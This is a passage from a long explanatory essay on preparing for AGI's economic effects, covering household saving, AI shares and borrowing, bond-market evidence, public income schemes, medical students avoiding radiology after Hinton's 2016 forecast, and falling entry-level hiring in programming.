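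Scott Alexander replied to the slogan in January 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He thinks it exploits well-off Silicon Valley people's worry about being less rich than future oligarchs. He thinks AI will probably either kill everyone or make everyone rich, with only a "tiny shoreline of possibilities" in between where a few people capture everything. Even then, he expects charity to be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and if he owned several galaxies, a tenth of them would provide a moon for everybody. Alexander would rather people spent the last years of the human era on something future historians will admire.

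The discussion below the post was more useful on saving. One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that if the present political order survives, citizens can vote themselves an income, and if it doesn't, nobody should expect the new rulers to respect their shares. Another replied that citizens don't vote themselves one now. A third, who had spent a career working with wealthy donors, found most of them sincere but had never seen them give enough, with few enough conditions, to raise living standards for most of the people they meant to help.

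The dilemma is a good argument against saving to become an oligarch, but a weaker one against saving for a difficult decade. Governments can protect property while being slow or stingy in providing public incomes, as many are today, and a person with two years' spending in the bank would then be much better off than one without. Alexander's reply mostly leaves out this case. A list of scenarios in the comments includes a future in which AI makes the world a hundred times richer, but not infinitely so, and moderately well-off Silicon Valley people are fine, which suggests that people who start with nothing might not be.

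*On Owning Galaxies* criticizes the assumption that property rights will survive superintelligence, and attributes it to a lack of imagination. Even if property rights do survive, Levin's reply to Eli about the extra $7,500 still applies. But that money could pay the rent for several months after a layoff, which is a better reason to save it than the prospect of owning galaxies.

### How long the savings would last

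Suppose a household takes home $60,000 a year, saves 20% of it for five years and spends the other $48,000. If its savings earn 5% a year above inflation, it ends up with about $66,300, enough for 1.4 years of its usual spending. If AI shares soar and its savings earn 30% a year, it has about $108,500, enough for 2.3 years. If they earn nothing, it has enough for 1.25 years.

The return makes so little difference because most of the money has not been invested for long. The saving rate matters more. A household that saved 40% of the same pay at a 5% return would have enough for 3.7 years of spending, partly because it would be used to living on less. If the first household cuts its spending by a quarter after losing the job, its $66,300 lasts 22 months.

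Saving more gives people time to retrain, move, or wait for the government to act, but it doesn't replace a wage. At a 5% return, the $66,300 would yield about $3,300 a year, or 7% of the household's spending. The household would need $960,000 to live on such returns indefinitely.

The exception is a world where 30% returns continue after the wages stop. The $108,500 would then bring in about $32,600 a year without shrinking, two-thirds of what the household spent, and a little over a year's further saving would cover the rest. So a modest portfolio could support a family through a growth explosion if the family had bought the right assets and kept them, and if the government didn't seize them or tax them heavily. A society growing that fast could also support the family with a fairly small tax.

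For most people, then, the most useful savings are those that cover the first year or so of spending. They would also help after an ordinary layoff, so they are worth having whether or not AGI lowers wages.

### AI shares and borrowed money

Buying AI shares can be a bet or a hedge. As a bet, the shares bring an unusual profit only if AI companies do better than other investors already expect. A commenter on the forum thread *How much money should we be saving for retirement* thinks share prices don't account for AGI arriving soon, and that investors who believe it will can expect their money to grow a thousandfold. A company worth $4 trillion would then be worth $4 quadrillion, roughly eight times all the wealth in the world today. Even at 30% a year, that growth would take 26 years.

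Companies are already spending on the assumption of enormous growth. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, and that forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Shareholders can also lose money even if the technology succeeds. The internet became at least as important as its promoters predicted, but the Nasdaq index, which is full of technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002.

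A hedge can be useful without beating the market, as long as it pays out when the household needs the money. AI shares might do that by rising as AI pushes wages down. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) calculates what such protection would cost. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote an outline and a set of tests, and AI agents then produced nearly all of the paper, including the model and the calculations.

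In the model, each year brings a small chance of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's own consumption falls by 25%. AI companies' dividends grow faster than the economy after the leap, so their stocks hedge against this loss, and worried households bid up the price in advance. With a 1% annual chance of the leap and no risk of extinction, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their current dividends, about twice the 13.3 times for other stocks.

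Listed shares also protect households only partly, because much of the gain may go to assets households can't buy, such as founders' stakes, many private companies, and companies that don't yet exist. The hedge suits some workers better than others. A translator whose fees fall as AI improves has some reason to own AI shares. An engineer at an AI company who owns them could lose both job and savings in a crash, and would do better to own other assets.

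Borrowing makes these differences much larger. The table gives illustrative figures for how many months of spending the household would have left after a boom or a bust. The household can keep its $66,300 in cash, put it in a broad index fund or AI shares, or borrow another $66,300 for a year at 8% and put the full $132,600 in AI shares. In the boom, AI shares triple and the index fund gains 50%. In the bust, AI shares lose 60% and the index fund loses 30%.

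| Where the money is | After a boom | After a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 17 months | 17 months |
| Broad index fund | 25 months | 12 months |
| AI shares | 50 months | 7 months |
| AI shares, half bought with borrowed money | 82 months | 5 months in debt |

Borrowing to invest has the highest average result if the boom and the bust are equally likely, which explains its appeal. But the first few months of spending money matter far more than the eightieth, because they keep a family housed and fed. Share crashes also often come with recessions, so the household may be looking for work just when it has no money left.

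The borrower can be right about AI and still lose money. Many brokers sell a customer's shares once the customer's own stake falls below a quarter of the portfolio's value. In this example, that would happen after the shares fell by one-third. If they then tripled, the household would miss the gain.

A fixed-rate mortgage is safer because the lender can't demand early repayment if share prices fall, but the borrower still has to make payments every month. A family that borrows an extra $50,000 against its home at 6% over 30 years to buy shares would owe about $300 more a month, even after losing its wages. Keeping a low-rate mortgage instead of repaying it early is a much milder way to invest borrowed money, and most people who follow Todd's advice on debt should probably go no further.

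### What bond and share prices suggest

Long fixed-rate debt pays off if interest rates rise. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, expect AGI to raise them, since people who expect to be rich or dead save less. The simplest version of their theory is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

The real interest rate is $r = \rho + \theta g$, where $\rho$ combines people's impatience and their annual risk of dying, $g$ is economic growth, and $\theta$ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\theta$ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

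In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in at least 20 years, but far below what he would expect if investors were confident of 30% growth at any time in the next two or three decades. He acknowledged that growth of 5% a year, which would itself be astounding, would be hard to detect in interest rates. He also thought it quite plausible that there would be a boom like that of the late 1990s, in which AI companies make a great deal of money but growth does not explode.

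Share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow as fast as the economy forever, a share's price is its next dividend divided by $r - g$. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\theta$ at 2, a share costs about 33 times its next dividend when growth is 2%, but only about 3 times when growth is 30%. In this case, a permanent growth explosion would cut the value of existing shares by nine-tenths on the day investors came to expect it, although shareholders would earn very high returns afterwards. With $\theta$ at 1, the price wouldn't change. This is why Chow and colleagues call the effect on shares ambiguous even when AI goes well. Shares in AI companies could do better if their dividends grew faster than the economy.

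Economists have since studied how bond prices respond to AI news, and the results don't fit the simple theory. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) now covers 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Around these dates, long-term yields on American government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. The drop came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. It was larger than chance would easily explain, and no group of three or fewer releases accounted for it.

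In a simple model, the average release corresponds to a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or a fall of about 0.1 points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome such as extinction or limitless abundance. Either would be an odd response to better AI, so other economists have proposed different explanations. Kung, Lustig and Paron question whether falling yields mean bad news for growth in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They argue that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, so investors would accept a lower return.

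Caleb Maresca's explanation, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), matters most to workers. In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls nearly to zero, and the extra return investors get for holding shares widens from 6 percentage points to more than 20. Andrews and Farboodi describe this type of explanation as one in which households that own risky assets get the gains, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Björkegren's result in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) might also fit this explanation. Yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run and which may spread the gains more widely.

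Interest rates have nevertheless risen in the 2020s, and some financial institutions, including Barclays, predicted in Reuters that AI investment would help keep them up. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether news about AI had driven the rise. They studied the real short-term rate that investors expect in the long run, which has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. When they added up its movements in the three days around each major model release, they found a total fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government borrowing accounted for roughly a fifth of the rise and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it, so most of it remains unexplained. These results show no sign that AI news has been pushing rates up, though investors may learn about AI on other days.

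A household shouldn't borrow heavily on the assumption that AGI will raise interest rates, because economists disagree about whether it will raise or lower them. Maresca has modelled both outcomes. If his later model is right, cash and government bonds would earn little while shares did very well. That is a reason to own some shares, but not to borrow to buy them.

### Public income support

Private saving also becomes less effective when everyone does it for the same reason. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households save more to gain control over AI labour. If each household's share is proportional to its wealth, one that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labour, but no share changes if every household becomes 10% richer. They have then all given up spending without gaining a larger share, which Maresca calls a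 form of prisoner's dilemma. This competition drives one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. It would stop if the government gave each household an equal share of the AI labour, because extra wealth would no longer increase a household's share.

Insurance would normally be cheaper than saving separately. Suppose one household in ten will lose three years of spending, or $144,000. A household saving on its own needs the full $144,000 to cover that loss, but a shared fund needs only $14,400 from each household. Private insurers can't easily offer this protection against AGI, because if most people lose their wages in the same few years, too few will be paying premiums to cover the claims. A government can still pay by taxing whoever gained. Ordinary unemployment insurance helps only at the beginning, since most American states pay it for no more than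 26 weeks.

Alaska shares income that doesn't come from labour. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has used the fund's earnings to pay almost every resident, including children, a yearly dividend. Residents don't have to prove need or look for work to receive it. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. That year, a family of four received $4,000, about one month's spending for the household in the earlier example.

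The payment is small because the state now spends most of what it takes from the fund on public services. The fund holds more than $100,000 for each resident, so a 5% return would be over $5,000 each per year. In 2016, during a budget crisis, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that the legislature could decide the amount each year. Alaska shows that a democracy can keep paying citizens from wealth that doesn't depend on their work, which is more than L Rudolf L's argument would suggest. But it also shows that politicians readily reduce the payment when they want the money for something else.

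A fund that could replace wages would have to be far larger. To pay 340 million Americans $1,000 a month from a 5% return, the country would need about $82 trillion, more than the American stock market was worth in 2025. The federal government has begun on a tiny scale with Trump Accounts, which provide $1,000 to invest in shares for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At an annual return of 5% above inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by the age of 18.

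Chen proposes a different approach, in which the government designs transfers in advance and starts paying them only if AI causes a sudden leap in output. Taxes normally waste some of the money they raise, but this matters less when there is far more to share. In the paper's extreme example, total consumption rises tenfold while the typical household's share drops to a twentieth of what it was, so the household's own consumption halves. If the government then takes 30% of the AI owners' consumption and loses 27% of the proceeds to waste, the household still ends up with 3.5 times what it had before AI. In the milder example, where AI raises total consumption by half, the same tax would turn the household's 25% loss into a gain of about 5%.

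A household can't achieve anything like this through its own saving, and it would pay nothing unless the leap happened. But the calculation assumes that the government can find and tax the AI owners' wealth, and that the owners don't move it abroad or block the law. In Chen's model, the prospect of transfers lowers the price of AI shares because households have less need to hedge. Someone who had bought the shares as protection would therefore lose money when the government promised transfers.

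Designing a redistribution scheme in advance is harder than calling for one. On the Mercatus Center podcast, Halperin was surprised by how little work economists had done on the best way to redistribute gains from AI, and said it wasn't clear what a universal basic income should look like. His interviewer, David Beckworth, expected public unrest to force governments to act if mass unemployment came. That may be right in a democracy, but a household with 1.4 years of savings could run out of money before the unrest leads to a law and the first payment. L Rudolf L gives another reason to settle on a scheme early, which is that workers can still bargain with the state while it needs their labour.

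## Medical students who avoided radiology after 2016

Choosing a medical specialty is harder to reverse than buying AI shares, because a doctor who trained in the wrong one needs years to train in another. Medical students had to weigh that risk after 2016, when one of the best-known AI researchers predicted that software would soon outperform radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Ten years is long enough to check both the forecast and the choices students made because of it.

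### Hinton's forecast

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the forecast at a machine learning conference in Toronto. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down, and said, "People should stop training radiologists now." According to the transcript in MRIquestions' *Is the singularity near*, he thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, since it would get far more experience. He allowed that it "might be ten years", but thought there were plenty of radiologists already.

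The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, found Hinton's argument compelling at the time and recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage challenged it. He now separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton was an expert on whether software would learn to read scans. But whether to stop training radiologists also depended on what else they do, how many scans hospitals would order and who could legally sign a report, and Hinton had no special knowledge of these matters.

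Students still had reason to take Hinton seriously. An American radiologist trains for at least five years after medical school, so someone who chose the specialty in 2017 would have qualified just after the earliest date he had predicted.

### What students said

In March 2018, Gong, Nugent and colleagues sent an online survey to all 17 Canadian medical schools and received 322 replies (*Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty*, 2019). Radiology was the first choice of 70 students. When the researchers asked everyone to rank it again as if AI didn't matter, the number rose to 84 (Ridley, *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*). So AI had put off about one in six of the students who would otherwise have ranked radiology first.

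Of the 133 students who ranked radiology among their top three choices, 68% thought AI would reduce the demand for radiologists, but only 29% thought it would replace them in the foreseeable future. Nearly half of those who ranked radiology first said that AI made them anxious about the choice.

Surveys elsewhere gave similar or larger figures. Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology* describes an American survey of 463 students, in which 17.7% ranked radiology first and 21.4% would have done so if they ignored AI. In Britain, *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* reports that about half of 484 students were less likely to consider radiology because of AI. A review of 21 studies, covered in AuntMinnie's *Medical students concerned about AI's impact on radiology*, found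 a pooled figure of 22.4%.

Canadian students who felt confident that they understood AI were less anxious, as were those with more experience of radiology. British students who had been taught about AI were also more likely to consider the specialty, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology*. This doesn't prove that learning about AI reduces fear, because students who already like radiology have more reason to read about the technology. Hinton understood AI far better than any of these students and was much more pessimistic, perhaps because he didn't know enough about radiologists' work.

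The surveys probably also attracted students who were especially interested in radiology. About a fifth of the Canadian and American respondents ranked it first, but only 5.9% of graduating American MD students applied for it in 2023, a strong year. Students also give up nothing by saying in a survey that they are worried.

### What students did

Applications are a better test. Most American medical graduates get their hospital training posts through a national system called the Match. Radiology had been losing popularity there well before Hinton spoke. *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?* found that interest among American students dropped every year from 2009 to 2013, and a student writing in Diagnostic Imaging attributed the low point of 2014–15 to a weak job market. Schilling, Gokli and Pfeifer (2023), in *Competitiveness of Diagnostic Radiology and Interventional Radiology*,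 calculated that applicants per post fell from 1.4 in 2009 to 1.04 in 2016. This recent history supported Hinton's claim that there were plenty of radiologists.

The number of applicants then rose from 1,402 in 2016 to 1,659 in 2018, according to official figures collected in a forum thread, *Trends in radiology applications over time*. Schilling and colleagues think a better job market drew students back. The number fell to 1,378 in 2020. Fear of AI may have kept some away, since students were telling researchers during those years that it worried them. The number then rose to a record of about 2,000 in 2023, when nearly one in five of the graduating American MD students who applied failed to get a place, according to Radiology Business' *This year's radiology match was the most competitive since 2001* (2023).

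Hospitals had little trouble finding radiology trainees. In 2020, American hospitals left 35 of 1,146 training posts unfilled, the most in any year from 2018 to 2025, according to APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. British hospitals have filled at least 99% of their posts every year since 2013. Students who avoided radiology because of AI therefore made hardly any difference to the number of radiologists, since other people mostly took their places.

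American applications to radiology have been falling again. APDR counted 15.5% fewer applicants for the 2026 Match than at the 2023 peak. Among American MD students, applications to radiology were 18.9% below their peak, compared with 9.8% for all specialties. More capable AI may be part of the reason, but nobody has shown this. In a recent survey of 401 Canadian students and junior doctors, summarised by RT Medical, AI discouraged 33% of those interested in radiology and encouraged 13%. Hospitals still filled all but 30 of 1,268 diagnostic radiology posts (AuntMinnie, 2026).

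### Pay, workload and AI in 2026

The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs in May 2026, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The number of working radiologists had grown by about 10% in a decade. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that average pay rose 48% between 2015 and 2025. Prices rose by about a third over roughly the same years, so the real gain was much smaller.

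British hospitals have fewer radiologists than they want, and they do more scans every year. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortage of consultants at 32%. The College represents radiologists and decides for itself how many the country needs, but other figures also suggest a shortage. In the latest year, complex scans in England rose by 9%, while the number of consultants in Britain rose by 4.3%. About four-fifths of department heads knew of patients who had got worse because staff shortages delayed their care.

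Three-quarters of British departments now use AI, and 58% use it to help interpret images. Nearly three-quarters of those say it has made no difference to their workload. Software that drafts reports seems more promising, but only 11% of departments have it, and only 24% of those say it has saved them work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford says detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its detections are false. American radiologists also use AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

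### Why better scan reading did not end the job

Hinton was partly right about the task. In 2017, a year after he spoke, researchers released CheXNet, which detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But Mousa found that most of the tools on sale in 2025 looked for a single problem in a single type of image, and that their accuracy could drop by up to 20 percentage points at a different hospital. Older software had already disappointed doctors. Seven American clinics that adopted it for mammograms around 2000 carried out 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Newer systems are broader, and Wu (2026) notes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some can write a preliminary interpretation or suggest a diagnosis.

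Even software that read scans perfectly would have replaced only part of a radiologist's work. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. The figure in the British census is 48%, including time spent reading scans with trainees. Radiologists spend the rest of their time advising other doctors, checking whether a requested scan is the right one, attending meetings about patients and teaching.

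Suppose AI had taken over all the reading on the day Hinton spoke, and the rest of radiologists' work had grown in proportion to the number of scans. If reading was 36% of their work, each radiologist could then have handled 1/(1 − 0.36) = 1.56 times as many scans. Hospitals would have needed fewer radiologists at first. But complex scans in England have recently increased by 5.9% a year, and at that rate the number needed would have returned to its earlier level in about eight years. If reading was 48% of their work, it would have taken a little over eleven.

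This calculation uses averages, and some radiologists do little except read scans. A commenter on Mousa's article pointed out that many now work from home and hardly ever speak to a patient or another doctor. In Britain, about a tenth of registered consultant radiologists work mainly for companies that read scans remotely. Radiologists who mostly read scans have much more to fear from better software than colleagues who spend the day doing biopsies.

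Demand can also grow because scans become quicker and cheaper. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one in Vancouver found that its radiologists could read nearly twice as many CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors got results sooner and ordered more scans, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. AI could have the same effect, but it can't explain much of the recent growth in Britain, where it has saved little time. The College attributes that growth to an ageing population, new clinical guidelines and emergency departments that order scans when a physical examination might be enough.

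Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. American regulators demand much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, because one software fault could harm thousands of patients.

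Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", according to AuntMinnie's rebuttal, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. If Katz is right, some radiology jobs depend on rules that a government could change much faster than a doctor could retrain.

### Hinton's revision and the limits of the example

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He now expected radiologists to work with AI, which would make them "a whole lot more efficient" (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). He has also said that his timing was off by about a factor of three (summarised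 in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*). That would extend his forecast from five years to fifteen, or until 2031, so it may yet prove right in its revised form.

People expected radiologists to be the first workers AI would displace. Gans argues that since such an exposed job has survived, we should be more confident about the others. That is reasonable for AI that does one part of a job. Knowing that software has overtaken people at a task is little help in predicting whether the job will exist in ten years.

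Radiologists kept their jobs largely because the software couldn't do the rest of their work. AGI, by definition, could also choose the scan, check the report and advise the surgeon. That would leave radiologists mainly with hands-on procedures and whatever the law reserves for humans. An economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez thought most jobs were reasonably safe only as long as AI doesn't become "sort of AGI".

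Radiology is also a poor sample of jobs because it is famous for a forecast that failed. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of the decisions about removing posts on Facebook, where no law requires a licensed professional to check them. Software developers don't have that legal protection either.

### What a student gave up by switching

An American student who gave up radiology for internal medicine in 2017 might have started hospital training in mid-2018. Internists train for three years, whereas most radiologists train for six, including a final year of specialisation. If a trainee earns $70,000 a year, an internist $300,000 and a radiologist $571,000, a classmate who chose radiology would fall $690,000 behind during the extra three years of training. After qualifying in mid-2024, the radiologist would earn $271,000 a year more than the internist and catch up in early 2027.

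So the student who switched has lost almost no money yet, but will lose about $2.7 million over the following decade if the difference in pay lasts. A student who moved to a specialty with equally long training and pay of $400,000 would already be about $430,000 behind. These figures are based on average earnings before tax, and new specialists may earn less. In Britain's National Health Service, consultants in every specialty share a pay scale, so a student who switched there gave up much less.

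On money alone, the American student should have avoided radiology only if they thought it at least 84% likely that the job would vanish just as they qualified. In that worst case, they would have spent three more years retraining as an internist, and choosing radiology would have cost them $1.38 million. If the job lasted for a 30-year career, they would have gained about $7.4 million. Giving less weight to distant earnings would lower the 84% threshold somewhat, but even ten years of a radiologist's pay would have covered both the longer training and the retraining.

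A student could have believed Hinton about the task and still put the risk to the job far below 84%. Someone who was 95% sure that AI would soon read scans better than radiologists, and saw a 30% chance that this would end the job, should have put the risk at about 29%. A student who liked internal medicine just as much had less to lose by leaving radiology. Interventional radiology, in which doctors use scans to guide needles and tubes through the body, was a better hedge than leaving the field because it involves much of the same training and far more manual work.

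### Training places

Despite Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, American programmes raised the number of diagnostic radiology posts from 1,099 in 2018 to 1,230 in 2025, by APDR's count. In 2026, they offered a record 1,478 posts across diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5% more than the year before, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026).

If hospitals had admitted no radiology trainees from 2017 to 2021, the country would now have about 5,500 fewer radiologists, the number who finished their main training between 2022 and 2026. That is nearly three-quarters of the number of jobs employers were advertising in May. Even halving the intake would have removed about 2,750. Once hospitals noticed the mistake, they would have waited at least five years for the first extra radiologist. A student who wrongly avoids radiology loses income and perhaps a job they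 would have enjoyed, but patients wait longer for a diagnosis if hospitals make the same mistake and stop training radiologists.

Training too many doctors is expensive as well, so programmes shouldn't ignore AI. They can change what they teach without cutting places. Wu argues that trainees still need to learn tasks they will hand over to software, because otherwise they won't recognise its mistakes.

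British hospitals have limited hiring in radiology because they lack money, not because of AI forecasts. In 2025, 38% of radiology departments had a hiring freeze, twice as many as the year before. Far more doctors want to train in radiology than there are places. Using economic modelling, the College estimates that 10% more training places would close half the shortage and save £100 million after ten years, compared with paying for overtime and outside companies. The estimate assumes that productivity improves by 1.9% a year.

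Hospitals are also short of the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have (Jones, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*). The University of California, San Francisco, is starting an 18-month course for its own employees and paying the $15,000 cost per person. Technologists in the region earn a median of about $142,000 and don't need a bachelor's degree. Someone who takes the course needs to predict what AI will do over the next few years, while a student starting medical school to become a radiologist has to predict further ahead, because qualifying takes about a decade.

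## Choosing skills as AI learned to program

In 2021, choosing a career seemed easy for a 15-year-old who liked computers. Software developers earned far more than most graduates, and adults kept telling teenagers to learn to code. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) recalls that his organisation, 80,000 Hours, gave the same advice about ten years earlier, just before demand rose sharply. Suppose the teenager followed that advice and started a computer science degree at an American state university in autumn 2024. They are now 20, with three semesters left, and AI has improved faster at programming than at almost anything else. Unlike the medical students who worried about radiology, they can already see what has happened to people a few years ahead of them.

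### Enrolment in computing and the trades

The number of American undergraduates majoring in computing more than doubled in the decade to 2024, to over 170,000, according to the Computing Research Association. It then began to fall, and when the association surveyed departments in autumn 2025, 62% had fewer computing undergraduates than a year before. The University of California had 6% fewer, its second consecutive decline. Graduate enrolment nationwide dropped by about 14%, though visas probably had as much to do with that as AI, because many of the students are foreign.

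According to the National Student Clearinghouse, community colleges that concentrate on vocational courses had about 871,000 students in spring 2025, nearly 12% more than a year earlier and almost 20% more than in 2020. The growth began when AI could write only short programs, so the cost of university and good pay in construction must explain part of it.

Students had some reason to hesitate about computing. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among recent computer science graduates at 6.1% in 2023, about twice the rate for art history graduates. But those with full-time jobs earned a median of $80,000, among the highest of any subject.

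### Entry-level jobs in payroll data

The most detailed evidence on entry-level jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for employers of more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, follow 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They first published the study in August 2025 and have updated it since. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, and compare how employment in each group has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

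Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The 13% and 16% reported in earlier versions came from regressions, so they aren't comparable. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

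Employers mostly caused the gap by hiring fewer young people, and didn't dismiss more of those they already had. That is much worse news for a student, who still has to be hired, than for a 30-year-old developer with a job. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because the less exposed jobs grew. Base pay hardly changed, though the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter a lot in software.

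Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. In some occupations people mostly hand over whole tasks, and in others they mostly work through problems with the model. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where people mostly handed over tasks. It didn't consistently fall in those where people mostly worked with the model, and workers over 40 did slightly better there.

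Programming is among the worst-affected occupations. Chandar (2026), a set of slides for California legislators, lists programmers, web developers, proofreaders and mathematicians among the occupations most exposed to AI, and bus and truck mechanics among the least. The first version of *Canaries* reports that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. In the October 2026 update of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, the number of developers in the youngest group is still far below its 2022 level, while the number over 35 has grown. Among home health aides, employment has grown fastest for the youngest. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that young people's employment in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th consecutive month of year-over-year decline.

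### Interest rates, the pandemic and other explanations

Critics of the study have proposed several causes besides AI for the drop in hiring. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A tax change in 2022 also stopped companies from deducting the whole cost of software development at once. If these caused the drop, the student might graduate into a recovery.

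Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. Young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth, or 17.8 points less after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. This adjustment is a weaker test than it looks, because the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. But the gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) could not yet say this as confidently in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changes the result little, so neither the tax change nor over-hiring in Silicon Valley can explain most of the gap.

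Remote work is a more plausible explanation, since employers may not want to train beginners they rarely meet. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. But it accounts for little of the link in the payroll data, where a gap of about 15 points remains.

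Adjusting for education changes the gap the most. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need degrees, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. It isn't obvious which figure to believe. If the pandemic damaged students' education, adjusting for degrees removes an effect that has nothing to do with AI. But language models are good at the sort of written-down knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove much of AI's real effect.

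During the pandemic, before ChatGPT, the exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed. They have since lost about 30 points, and the first 13 only reversed that gain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now thinks causes other than AI probably explain the declines before 2024.

Government surveys show a much smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in the American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points at ADP's clients. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. They show nearly the same gap, 21 and 23 points, in professional, information and financial services, where a computer science graduate is most likely to look for work. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in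 Britain and the United States.

AI probably accounts for a growing part of the gap. A student graduating in 2028 can't count on a recovery, because the decline has continued for more than three years after the pandemic boom had unwound. Hiring of young people has also weakened in jobs less exposed to AI. Over the past year, young women's employment fell by 5.4% in the most exposed occupations but also by 3.6% in the least exposed, so changing subject wouldn't necessarily have helped.

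### Why automation can raise the value of other skills

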